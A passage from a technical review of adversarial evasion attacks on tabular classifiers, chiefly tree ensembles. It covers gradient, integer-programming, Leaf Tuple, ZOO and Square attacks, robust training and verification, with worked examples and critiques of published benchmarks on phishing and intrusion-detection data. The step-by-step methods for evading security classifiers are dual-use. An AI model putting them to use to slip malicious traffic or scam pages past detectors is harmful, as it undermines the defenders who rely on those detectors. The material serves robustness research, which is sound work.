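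FGSM, BIM and PGD caused errors most reliably. Their success curves were almost identical on several datasets, so the extra steps in BIM and PGD gained little. Carlini–Wagner was erratic, reaching nearly 100% success on three of the four models for the electricity-price dataset but barely beating random noise on some other datasets. For each value of c, He and colleagues gave it only ten optimisation steps, which may be too few.

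Their success rates count every misclassified input, including those the model got wrong before the attack. The logistic regression correctly classified only 63.7% of the inputs in Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%.

He and colleagues also measured how noticeable the changes were. One measure was the L2 distance from the original, and another was the share of altered inputs that were statistical outliers. On Adult, a census dataset, they found:

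| Attack | L2 distance | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | mostly 0.64 to 1.96; PGD up to 4.42 | nearly 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.30 to 0.41 | 20–46% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.00 to 0.13 | 14–34% |

They conclude that DeepFool best balances success and subtlety. The broad pattern is expected, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner try to make small changes, while FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would succeed.

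Some of the finer comparisons are unsound. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed against the logistic regression on the phoneme dataset, since it changed no features and had an average distance of zero, but He et al. treat this as a sign of its effectiveness.

They also say that PGD achieves its success at the expense of closeness, and give 0.3 as the common budget for PGD, BIM and FGSM. Adult has 105 features after encoding, so a change of at most 0.3 in each has an L2 length of at most 0.3 × √105, or 3.07. PGD's distance of 4.42 is impossible at that budget, but possible at the budget of 1 that their appendix lists for PGD on that model. For FTTransformer on the breast-cancer data, the appendix lists budgets of 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM, and the distances were 2.11 and 0.34. PGD probably made larger changes than BIM there because it had ten times the budget.

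He et al. also encode categorical features as columns of zeros and ones. Against the networks, FGSM and BIM left almost all of these columns unchanged, while PGD changed about half. They attribute this to PGD's projection, but I think its random start is a likelier reason. If the gradient for these columns is zero, steps based on its sign don't change them, but a random start shifts them all. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would then undo about half of the shifts. In that case, PGD's changes to the categories are mostly noise.

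A step-size problem also appeared in the benchmark. Against FTTransformer, BIM's success rate fell as the budget grew, from 100% to about 40% on one dataset. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the search must have caused the decline. The decline disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, which suggests that the steps had been too long in this case.

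### Transformers and tabular foundation models

He and colleagues suggest that attention may give transformers some inherent robustness, because attacks on them often needed larger budgets. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites the benchmark as support for TabTransformer's architectural robustness. These claims warrant caution because the BIM result shows that a transformer can look robust when the attack is poorly configured.

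Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, provide stronger evidence against the idea. They attacked TabTransformer and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic tables. At prediction time it takes the new row along with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and needs no further training. The attacker knew the weights and the context but could change only the new row.

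They used CAPGD, a version of PGD that keeps the altered record valid, and then CAA, which follows CAPGD with a search that needs no gradients. The figures below are the percentages of positive-class inputs, such as phishing addresses, that each model still classified correctly at a budget of 0.5:

| Model and data | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
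| TabTransformer, credit | 70.2 | 36.9 | 5.6 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL, phishing | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| XGBoost, phishing | 97.4 | not applicable | 16.3 |

TabTransformer's 8.3% on the phishing data was the lowest of the nine models tested. TabICL looked robust on the same data under the gradient attack alone, but not after the search was added. This suggests that TabICL's gradients were not very useful to the attack, as in gradient masking, although Djilani and colleagues do not test this. CAPGD also ran for only ten steps, and its repairs to invalid records may have undone some of its progress. Even the 20.2% is probably too high, because raising the search from 50 to 200 rounds on this dataset more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models.

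Under CAA, TabICL scores 20.2% and XGBoost scores 16.3%. Comparing TabICL's 82.9% under CAPGD with XGBoost's score under CAA would wrongly suggest that the network is far more robust. Testing XGBoost with ZOO alone is the same mistake, but in XGBoost's favour.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa et al., 2026) compares a PGD attack with a control, random noise of the same maximum size, on newer foundation models for intrusion detection. At a budget of 0.30 on one dataset, PGD's success rate against TabPFN-2.5 was 54 percentage points higher than the noise's. Against TabICL on the other dataset, PGD led by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 but by less than one point at 0.50, because noise alone fooled the model almost as often. The attack's step sizes add up to nearly five times the budget, so this PGD could reach the maximum allowed perturbation. However, it followed the gradients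 of a separate network trained to imitate each model, so the results don't show whether TabICL's own gradients are uninformative.

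## Attacks that read the structure of a tree ensemble

PGD fails on a tree ensemble because the gradient is zero wherever it is defined, but an attacker with the model file can search the ensemble's boxes instead. Some of these searches are exact, meaning they return the minimal evasion distance rather than an upper bound on it.

### Why an exact search can be slow

In their NP-completeness proof, Kantchelian and colleagues rewrite another hard problem, 3-SAT, as a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause.

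The ensemble has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for true. Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. The example clause is false only on the path where a is false, b is true and c is false. That path's leaf returns −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf returns +1. If an input satisfies all the clauses, the trees' outputs add up to m. If it violates even one, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. A method that could quickly find an input with a positive score in any ensemble, whenever one exists, would therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows a method that does.

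These trees have only three levels, so the difficulty comes from satisfying many of them at once.

Attackers usually know some input with the label they want, such as an ordinary email, but finding the nearest one can still be hard. Suppose the ensemble has one more feature, and changing it by a large amount produces the wanted label. The attacker then has an evading input, but must still solve the same 3-SAT problem to find out whether a nearer one exists.

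Some special cases are easier, and Zhang and colleagues cite two 2019 papers that solve them exactly in reasonable time. One case is a single tree. Each of its leaves is one box, so the attacker can calculate how far the input must move to enter each leaf with a different label, then choose the nearest. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 such calculations, whatever the norm.

The other case is an ensemble of boosted stumps, which are trees with one split each, as in the three-tree example. No stump combines two features, so the attacker can treat each feature separately. The example input scores +3 and each flipped tree lowers the score by 2, so the attacker has to lower it by 4. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, changing x1 can lower the score by 2, but changing x2 can't lower it at all. With a budget of 0.08, changing each feature can lower the score by 2, and the input evades. L0 is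 just as easy, because the attacker can rank the features by how much each can lower the score. Here, changing x1 alone can lower it by 4.

Finding the smallest evasive change under the L1 or L2 norm is harder, even for stumps. Crossing each threshold adds some distance and lowers the score by some amount, and the attacker wants the set of crossings that lowers the score enough with the least total distance. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard.

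### The attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack on tree ensembles in general as a mixed-integer linear program, a minimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums and some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial and open-source solvers exist for such programs, so the attacker only has to describe the trees in that form.

Every distinct split gets a variable that is 1 if the input passes its test and 0 otherwise. In the example, p₁ = 1 means x1 ≤ 0.45, p₂ = 1 means x2 ≤ 0.42, and p₃ = 1 means x1 ≤ 0.30. Any input with x1 ≤ 0.30 also has x1 ≤ 0.45, so the program needs the consistency constraint p₃ ≤ p₁. Without it, the solver could return p₃ = 1 and p₁ = 0, which no input can produce.

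Every leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input ends at that leaf. In tree t, ℓₜ⁻ is the variable for the leaf that returns −1, and ℓₜ⁺ is the variable for the leaf that returns +1. The two must add up to 1, and ℓₜ⁻ must equal pₜ. In a deeper tree, the variables for the leaves on the root's "true" side must add up to the root's split variable. The input may never reach a lower node, so the constraint there is looser. A leaf on the node's "true" side can be active only if the node's split variable is 1, and a leaf on the "false" side only if it is 0. Once the split variables are whole numbers, these constraints force the leaf variables to be whole numbers too, so the solver only has to branch on the split variables.

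The misclassification constraint multiplies each leaf variable by the leaf's value and requires the total to fall on the other side of the cutoff. For L∞, the objective is a single variable b, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature. The change in x1 is 0.05 if p₁ alone is 1, and 0.20 if p₃ is 1 as well, which is 0.05p₁ + 0.15p₃. The whole program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & b \\
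\text{subject to}\;\; & p_3 \le p_1 \\
& \ell_t^- + \ell_t^+ = 1, \quad \ell_t^- = p_t \quad (t = 1,2,3) \\
& \sum_{t=1}^{3} (\ell_t^+ - \ell_t^-) \le 0 \\
& 0.05\,p_1 + 0.15\,p_3 \le b, \quad 0.08\,p_2 \le b \\
& p_1, p_2, p_3 \in \{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Substituting the split variables into the misclassification constraint gives 3 − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ≤ 0, so at least two of them must be 1. Only three combinations satisfy this and the consistency constraint:

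| p₁, p₂, p₃ | Nearest such input | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.45, 0.42) | 0.08 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (0.30, 0.50) | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0.30, 0.42) | 0.20 | 2 |

The L∞ solution is the first row, at 0.08. For L0, the attacker drops b and minimises p₁ + p₂, which counts the changed features. The sum omits p₃ because an input that crosses x1's lower threshold has already crossed the higher one. The L0 solution is the second row, which changes only x1.

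Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking every combination. The solver first allows the split variables to take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve. In the L∞ example, this gives b = 0.046, with p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.58. No input has those values, but allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, so the true distance is at least 0.046. The solver then tries the two possible values of p₂ separately. With p₂ = 0, even the fractional minimum is 0.125. With p₂ = 1, it is 0.08, and the input (0.45, 0.42) achieves it with every split variable equal to 0 or 1. The solver can therefore discard the first branch, which proves that 0.08 is the minimum.

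A solver that runs out of time still has a lower bound and possibly an evading input, so it can often bound the true distance from both sides. The attacker can also add constraints that keep inputs valid, such as requiring a record to belong to exactly one of several categories.

### Symbolic prediction

The program can take a long time to solve, so Kantchelian and colleagues also devised a faster, approximate attack for L0. It changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and repeats until the label changes.

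Finding that feature takes the most computation. Each threshold adds another value to try, and a simple search would run the whole ensemble for each value. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 can have 15,000 splits, so choosing one feature could take 15,000 runs through all 1,000 trees, or about 60 million threshold tests.

Symbolic prediction visits each node at most once. It follows both branches of every split, tracks which feature values lead down each one, and abandons a branch if reaching it would require changing more than one feature. At each leaf it reaches, it records the feature to change, the range of values that would work, and the effect on the tree's output. Adding up the recorded effects across the trees gives the score for every possible change to one feature.

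In the example, the three trees produce one record each. The first tree's output falls by 2 when x1 is lowered to 0.45 or less, the second's when x2 is lowered to 0.42 or less, and the third's when x1 is lowered to 0.30 or less. Setting x1 to 0.30 therefore lowers the outputs of both the first and third trees and reduces the score by 4, so the attack finds the best L0 change in one step.

The formulas given by Kantchelian and colleagues imply a speedup of at most roughly a factor of the number of trees, although they call it exponential. That is still a large speedup for an ensemble of 1,000 trees. However, the attack doesn't consider leaves that can be reached only by changing two features, so it may stall when only a joint change would help.

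### Boosted trees, a forest and a network on two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used these tools in the 2016 comparison where tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four norms. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel digit images. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, the random forest had 80 trees of depth up to 22, and the network had three hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units. All three misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images.

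The researchers picked 100 test images that all seven of their models classified correctly and looked for the nearest evading input to each. An RBF support vector machine, which scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples, appeared to be the hardest model to evade.

The solver found exact distances for only five of the models: the two tree ensembles, two linear models and a "max-out" model, which scores each class by the highest of 30 linear functions. For the network and the support vector machine, the researchers used projected gradient descent or, for L0, a search over one feature at a time. These attacks give only upper bounds on the distance, so an exact search might shrink the network's lead over the trees.

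The comparison with the other three models is sounder because the distances are exact for both the trees and those models. The max-out model is equivalent to a shallow neural network, and its distances were similar to those measured for the deeper network. The trees were therefore easier to evade than at least one simple kind of network on this task. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's headline claim, but it does not depend on comparing exact distances with inexact ones.

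The task is also narrow. It involves only two digits, the attacker can change every pixel freely, and the researchers tuned the models only for accuracy. Different data or training could change the result, and the rest of the paper shows how much training matters.

### Training on evading inputs

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden the boosted model with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they used symbolic prediction to alter all 11,876 training images, changing at most 28 pixels in each to make the current model as wrong as possible. They then fitted the next tree to the original images and the altered ones, which kept their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images. The trees had to be six levels deep instead of four, but the error on clean images fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

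The evidence that hardening weakened the model under L1, L2 and L∞ is stronger than the evidence that it helped under L0. The exact search on the hardened model was still running after a day, so the researchers instead reported the distance to the nearest evading input that the solver had found after an hour, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. Under L1, L2 and L∞, these bounds were below the original model's exact distances, so the hardened model was weaker. Under L0 the bound was higher, but this doesn't prove that the hardened model was stronger, since a longer search might have found a nearer input.

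The researchers don't explain why L0 training weakened the model in the other norms. The training may have made the model's output depend on many pixels, so that no 28 of them could determine the label. An L0 attacker then has to change more pixels, but an L∞ attacker can shift all of them a little, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel.

Later training methods avoided this trade-off on most data. Zhang and colleagues computed exact distances for ordinary boosted models and for models trained with a 2019 method by Chen and colleagues, which takes account of an L∞ attacker when it chooses each split. These are some of their average distances, with features scaled to between 0 and 1:

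| Data | L∞, ordinary | L∞, robust | L2, ordinary | L2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.065 | 0.313 | 0.183 | 0.762 |
| All ten digits | 0.014 | 0.270 | 0.043 | 0.670 |
| Clothing images | 0.013 | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.233 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| Particle physics | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

Robust training increased the average distance to the nearest evading input in both norms on eight of the nine datasets that had both ordinary and robustly trained models. On the ninth, ijcnn, both distances fell. The averages come from samples of different sizes, but that can hardly explain a nineteenfold increase in L∞ distance on the ten digits. The distance therefore depends partly on how a tree ensemble is trained, and the 2016 ranking describes trees trained in the ordinary way.

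### The Leaf Tuple attack

Exact distances are often too slow to compute. On one particle-physics dataset, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 52 minutes per input to compute the exact L∞ distance. Their attack, Leaf Tuple, took 0.036 seconds and found changes that were almost as small.

Leaf Tuple starts from an input that already evades and brings it closer to the original. It describes an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves that the input reaches, with one leaf per tree. Every tuple that a real input can produce corresponds to a box, and the attack considers only the point in that box closest to the original. At each step:

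1. It lists the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf.
2. It drops those that no input can produce and those that don't evade.
3. It moves to the tuple whose closest point is nearest to the original, and stops if none is nearer than the current one.

Suppose the attack starts at (0.30, 0.42) in the three-tree example. All three trees return −1, so the score is −3, and the L∞ distance from the original is 0.20. Changing the third tree's leaf allows x1 to be anywhere above 0.30 and up to 0.45. The score rises to −1, which still evades the model, and the closest point to the original is now (0.45, 0.42), at a distance of 0.08. From there, changing any one leaf either makes the model flag the input again or moves it farther from the original, so the attack stops. The integer program showed that 0.08 is the minimum distance.

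The attack only needs to try the trees whose walls keep the point from moving closer. At (0.30, 0.42), these are the second and third trees. The first tree's wall is at 0.45, so changing that tree's leaf can't bring the point closer. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut never misses a closer neighbour. With it, a step on a large ensemble takes about as much computation as running the model once.

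The attack's success depends on its starting point, though. From (0.30, 0.50), which is also 0.20 from the original, it makes no progress. Changing the third tree's leaf raises the score to +1, so the input no longer evades. Changing the second tree's leaf lowers the score to −3 but leaves the distance at 0.20. Reaching (0.45, 0.42) requires both changes, and neither is an improvement on its own. To reduce the risk of getting stuck, Zhang and colleagues start from 20 random evading inputs. When a search does get stuck, they shift some features at random and try again.

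They also tested two simpler designs. One moved a single feature across its nearest boundary at each step. The other could switch a tree to any of its leaves and repaired the input afterwards. On MNIST, without the random shifts, the first found changes with an average L2 size of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for Leaf Tuple. The second found smaller changes, averaging 0.081, but took more than 20 times as long.

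The full version of Leaf Tuple came closest to the true minimum on random forests, where its average L2 changes were at most 7% larger than the minimum on any dataset. On ordinary boosted models, its average L∞ changes were between 1.00 and 2.15 times the minimum, so a researcher who relies on it alone could overstate a boosted model's average minimum change by a factor of about two.

### Attacking one model many times

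An attacker registering thousands of scam domains has to evade the same model repeatedly, as does a researcher measuring robust accuracy on a large test set. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, speed up such attacks by reusing what earlier ones found. They noticed that attacks on one ensemble keep changing the same few features. Among 10,000 evading inputs for an MNIST model, fewer than a tenth of the pixels each changed in more than 5% of cases.

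Their method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It then freezes all but the most frequently changed features at their values in the next input. A split on a frozen feature has a known outcome, so the method can delete the split and the branch that the input won't take. The smaller trees give the integer program fewer variables. On average the method kept only 17% of the features.

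Any input that evades the smaller ensemble also evades the full one, because it never reaches the deleted branches. However, a failed search on the smaller ensemble does not prove that the full one has no evading input within the budget. If an attacker freezes x2 in the three-tree example, the second tree always returns +1, and the only way to evade is to lower x1 to 0.30. With an L∞ budget of 0.10, the search finds no evading input, although (0.45, 0.42) evades the full ensemble and is well within the budget.

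Cascioli and colleagues call this a false negative. They choose the number of features with a statistical test that aims to keep the false-negative rate below 25%, and the average rate in their experiments was 7.5%. They offer a mixed version that searches the full ensemble when the search of the smaller one finds no adversarial example. Searching only the smaller ensemble was on average 9 times as fast as a full search, and the mixed version was 4 times as fast.

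The mixed version finds an evading input whenever the full search would, so it doesn't change robust accuracy. But it can overstate the minimal evasion distance, because it accepts the first evasion it finds, and a nearer one may involve a frozen feature. In the example, with a budget of 0.30, it could stop at a distance of 0.20 when the true minimum is 0.08.

They applied these shortcuts to the exact integer program and to Veritas, an approximate attack. Veritas builds up a combination of leaves that a single input could reach, guided by an estimate of how far each choice can push the score. It was 25 to 60 times as fast as Leaf Tuple on four datasets, with the same success rate. But Veritas searched for the most confident mistake within a fixed budget, while Leaf Tuple searched for the smallest change that would cause a mistake.

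### Proving that no evasion exists

Measuring robust accuracy requires only a yes or no for each input, so a solver can check whether the program has any solution within the budget. If there is none, the solver has verified that the model is robust on that input. The size of ensemble a solver can handle depends heavily on the data. Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact program on boosted models with 50 trees of depth 6. It checked 10,000 inputs in about 10 minutes on a forest-cover dataset, but on a particle-physics dataset it reached a six-hour limit with 43% of the inputs unchecked.

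Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how solving time grows with model size. They solved Kantchelian and colleagues' program with SCIP, an open-source solver, on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. The time rose exponentially, or nearly so, with both the number of trees and their depth. On the larger datasets, deeper forests also had shorter evasion distances, while the number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them. This suggests estimating a large forest's distances by solving the program for a forest with a tenth of the trees and about the same depth, which was between 10 and more than 1,000 times as fast.

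The sources disagree about which kind of ensemble is harder to solve. Gerlach and colleagues found that forests took about ten times as long as boosted models, and Cascioli and colleagues also found forests slower. In Zhang and colleagues' L2 tests, the exact program was faster on the forest than on the boosted model for all nine datasets. The models differed in size. For example, Cascioli and colleagues' forests were deeper than their boosted models. This evidence doesn't show a general advantage for either kind.

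Gerlach and colleagues also compared ordinary and robustly trained ensembles, and found the largest gap on a card-fraud dataset. An attack with a tiny L∞ budget of 0.00015 cut an ordinary forest's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.10, while a robustly trained boosted model scored 0.78 before and after the attack. The boosted model might be very robust, but its score would also stay the same if it always predicted the majority class. The researchers warn that this kind of shortcut can be mistaken for robustness. Cascioli and colleagues mention another approach, training ensembles that are quick to verify by design, but say current versions lose a lot of accuracy.

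Other recent work analyzes more than one input at a time. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) considers global robustness, which requires that no small change to any possible input alters its label. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) builds on related work, including a verifier that Ahmad and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025.

The newest exact results for single inputs point the opposite way from the 2016 comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* applied the integer program to a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees with depth 8, both trained to detect network attacks. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, it proved that the forest still detected at least 98.8% of the attack traffic and XGBoost at least 99.3%, whatever the attacker did within the rules. Across all runs, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 cases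 undecided. It ran out of time on some of the undecided cases. On others, it returned an input that did not fool the actual model, so every solution is worth checking against that model.

On the same data and at the same budget, a query attack reduced detection to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. At a budget of 0.2, which the paper describes as more realistic, the gap was much smaller. Detection was at least 99.8% for the trees, and 90.9% and 94.6% for the networks. The trees' figures are proven minimums and a better attack could only lower the networks' figures, so the trees were more robust than these networks under the paper's rules.

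Those rules may explain much of the result. The MNIST attacker could change every pixel, but this attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, and none that describe the server's replies or the connection's flags. The paper suggests that many of the trees' splits use the protected features, but doesn't test this. Running the program again with all 82 features open to change would show how much of the trees' robustness comes from the rules.

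## Query attacks that use the model's scores

An attacker without the model file cannot run a solver on its trees, but many classifiers return a probability with each answer. The attacker can compare the probabilities of slightly different inputs to find out which changes bring an input closer to being misclassified. Some score-based attacks use these comparisons to estimate the gradients that a white-box attacker would compute. Others try random changes and keep the ones that do this.

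### Estimating slopes with ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to networks whose weights the attacker can't see. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. Let J(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to lower. To estimate its slope in feature i, the attacker sends two queries, one with the feature raised by a width h and one with it lowered by h:

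$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x+h\,e_i)-J(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where eᵢ is an increase of 1 in feature i alone. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image. They compute J from the logarithms of the returned probabilities, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

At two queries per feature, one full gradient for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, would require 536,406 queries. ZOO instead updates only a random selection of features at a time, 128 in the researchers' implementation. Each update uses Adam, an optimiser that sets a feature's step from running averages of its slope and squared slope. For large images, ZOO first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit. It then refines the pattern, using more queries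 on the regions that have changed most.

ZOO did about as well as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack against networks that classify digits and small photographs, though it took longer. Chen and colleagues add that it could in principle attack other kinds of classifier. But the convergence results they cite and their choice of a tiny h both assume a smooth function. The estimate's error on such a function shrinks with h², so a smaller h is better until rounding errors dominate. Reducing h on a tree ensemble only makes it less likely that either query lands in a different box.

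### Finite differences on the three trees

In the three-tree example, the input (0.50, 0.50) scores +3, and J can be the score itself. With h = 0.01, the attacker queries x1 at 0.49 and 0.51. Both inputs lie in the original box and score +3, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens for x2.

With h = 0.10, the lower query sets x1 to 0.40. The first tree returns −1, the total is +1, and the estimate is (3 − 1)/0.20 = 10. Lowering x2 to 0.40 flips the second tree and also gives an estimate of 10. Both estimates are positive, so an attacker can lower both features by 0.08 to reach (0.42, 0.42), which scores −1 and evades.

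| Width h | Two-sided estimate for x1 | Two-sided estimate for x2 | Forward estimate for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

For the single neuron, every width gives the true slope of 4. For the trees, the estimate measures the average change across an interval, so it depends on which thresholds the interval contains. At h = 0.05, the attacker learns about x1 but not x2, and lowering x1 alone by 0.08 isn't enough.

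The last column shows a shortcut that saves queries. A forward difference compares the original input with a single raised copy:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x+h\,e_i)-J(x)}{h}.$$

Forward differences use the same query at x for every feature, so d features need d + 1 queries instead of 2d. But every threshold in the example lies below the input, so raising a feature never crosses one, and the forward difference is zero at any width. Lowering each feature by 0.08 would detect both jumps.

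ZOO can't start when every slope estimate is zero. Adam's step is proportional to the average of those estimates, which is also zero, and the distance penalty in the Carlini–Wagner objective has zero slope at the original input, so it doesn't move the input either.

*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) uses a different estimate for ensembles that include trees. It changes all the features together along a random direction u of length 1:

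$$\hat g = \frac{J(x+\sigma u)-J(x)}{\sigma}\,u.$$

This is also a forward difference, but half of all directions lower any given feature, so it can detect thresholds on both sides. With σ = 0.20 and u = (−0.6, −0.8), the attacker queries (0.38, 0.34), which scores −1, and the estimate is (12, 16). With the opposite direction, the estimate is zero. Averaging over many directions approximates, up to a constant factor, the slope of a blurred score in which the steps have become ramps. The blur has to be wide enough, though, because with 43 features a typical feature moves by only about 15% of σ.

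### Random search with Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with slopes altogether. Their L∞ attack on images works as follows:

1. Shift every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down at random, in vertical stripes one pixel wide.
2. Pick a random square. In each colour channel, set all its pixels to their original values plus ε, or all to their original values minus ε.
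3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt uses one query. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. In a run of 10,000 queries, the share of pixels in the square halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and four more times after that. On ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier L∞ attack.

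Apart from clipping to the valid range of pixel values, every pixel is always exactly ε from its original value. The search therefore visits only the corners of the region that the budget allows. In the three-tree example with a budget of 0.08, there are four:

| Corner | Score |
|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.58) | +3 |
| (0.58, 0.42) | +1 |
| (0.42, 0.58) | +1 |
| (0.42, 0.42) | −1 |

Only the last corner evades the model, but the search can reach it from any other corner. From (0.58, 0.58), switching either feature lowers the score to +1, so the attack keeps that change. Switching the other feature then lowers the score to −1. Square Attack succeeds where testing each feature separately failed because it keeps the first change while it tries the second.

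Square Attack still needs partial progress to show up in the margin. Step 3 rejects a change that leaves the margin the same, so the search can't move across a flat region towards a distant edge. In the earlier example with a 20-feature chain, every wrong guess scored +1, so Square Attack would do no better than random guessing. But if only two or three features have to change together, a large early square may happen to include them all.

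Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence for a variant of Square Attack, but only on smooth functions, and one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the squares they use. Tree ensembles aren't smooth, so the case for using the attack on them depends on its empirical results. The researchers chose stripes and squares for images partly because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. Tabular data has no neighbouring pixels, so a "square" can only be a group of features.

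The Cube attack, from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), is a similar attack designed for boosted trees. It also tries only corners, using a "(1+1)" evolutionary search, which makes one altered copy of the current input at a time and keeps the better of the two. It was meant to generate training examples quickly.

A corner search can miss an evading region that lies entirely inside the budget, for example when a tree returns −1 only in a narrow band. The Cube paper argues that this is unlikely when budgets are small. Its attack gives a lower bound on the model's error under the best possible attack, and a separate calculation gives an upper bound. The bounds were close in the paper's experiments, so the attack can't have missed much there.

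### Three query attacks on four security datasets

Rajhans and Khawarey ran ZOO and Square Attack on random forests and XGBoost models in their second study, from July 2026. They also ran HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that searches along the boundary using only labels. The four datasets cover phishing pages, general network traffic, traffic from connected devices and encrypted traffic:

| Data | Records used | Features | ZOO queries per budget | Square Attack queries |
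|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10,000 | 48 | 980 | 150 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 82,332 | 43 | 880 | 150 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 40,000 | 10 | 220 | 150 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 20,000 | 83 | 1,680 | 150 |

On the first two datasets, each ensemble had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 for the forest and 6 for XGBoost. On the other two, each had 100 trees, with maximum depths of 8 and 5. The researchers tested ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. They attacked 300 test inputs with ZOO and Square Attack but only 120 with HopSkipJump, which was slower.

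The first column of results below is accuracy without an attack. The others are Robustness Index (RI) values.

| Data | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
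| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack gave the lowest RI in all eight rows, although it used fewer queries than ZOO on every dataset. It ran for 150 queries, compared with 10,000 in the original schedule, so a longer run might lower these values further.

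The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost persisted when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, each of which changed the training split, the models and the choice of test inputs. The average gap ranged from 0.534 to 0.575 across the four datasets, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

They report no such repeats for the comparison between the forest and XGBoost, and neither model did consistently better. Under Square Attack, XGBoost did far worse than the forest on the phishing data, but the forest did worse on UNSW-NB15, where its accuracy fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. The differences on the other two datasets were 0.022 and 0.054. With 300 inputs, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03 from sampling alone, so both differences could be due to chance.

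The forest did far worse on UNSW-NB15 than the forest in the previous section, which provably detected nearly 99% of attack traffic at a larger nominal budget. The two tests used different data and also different rules for the attacker. Rajhans and Khawarey's attacker can change every feature independently, even if no real connection could produce the resulting record.

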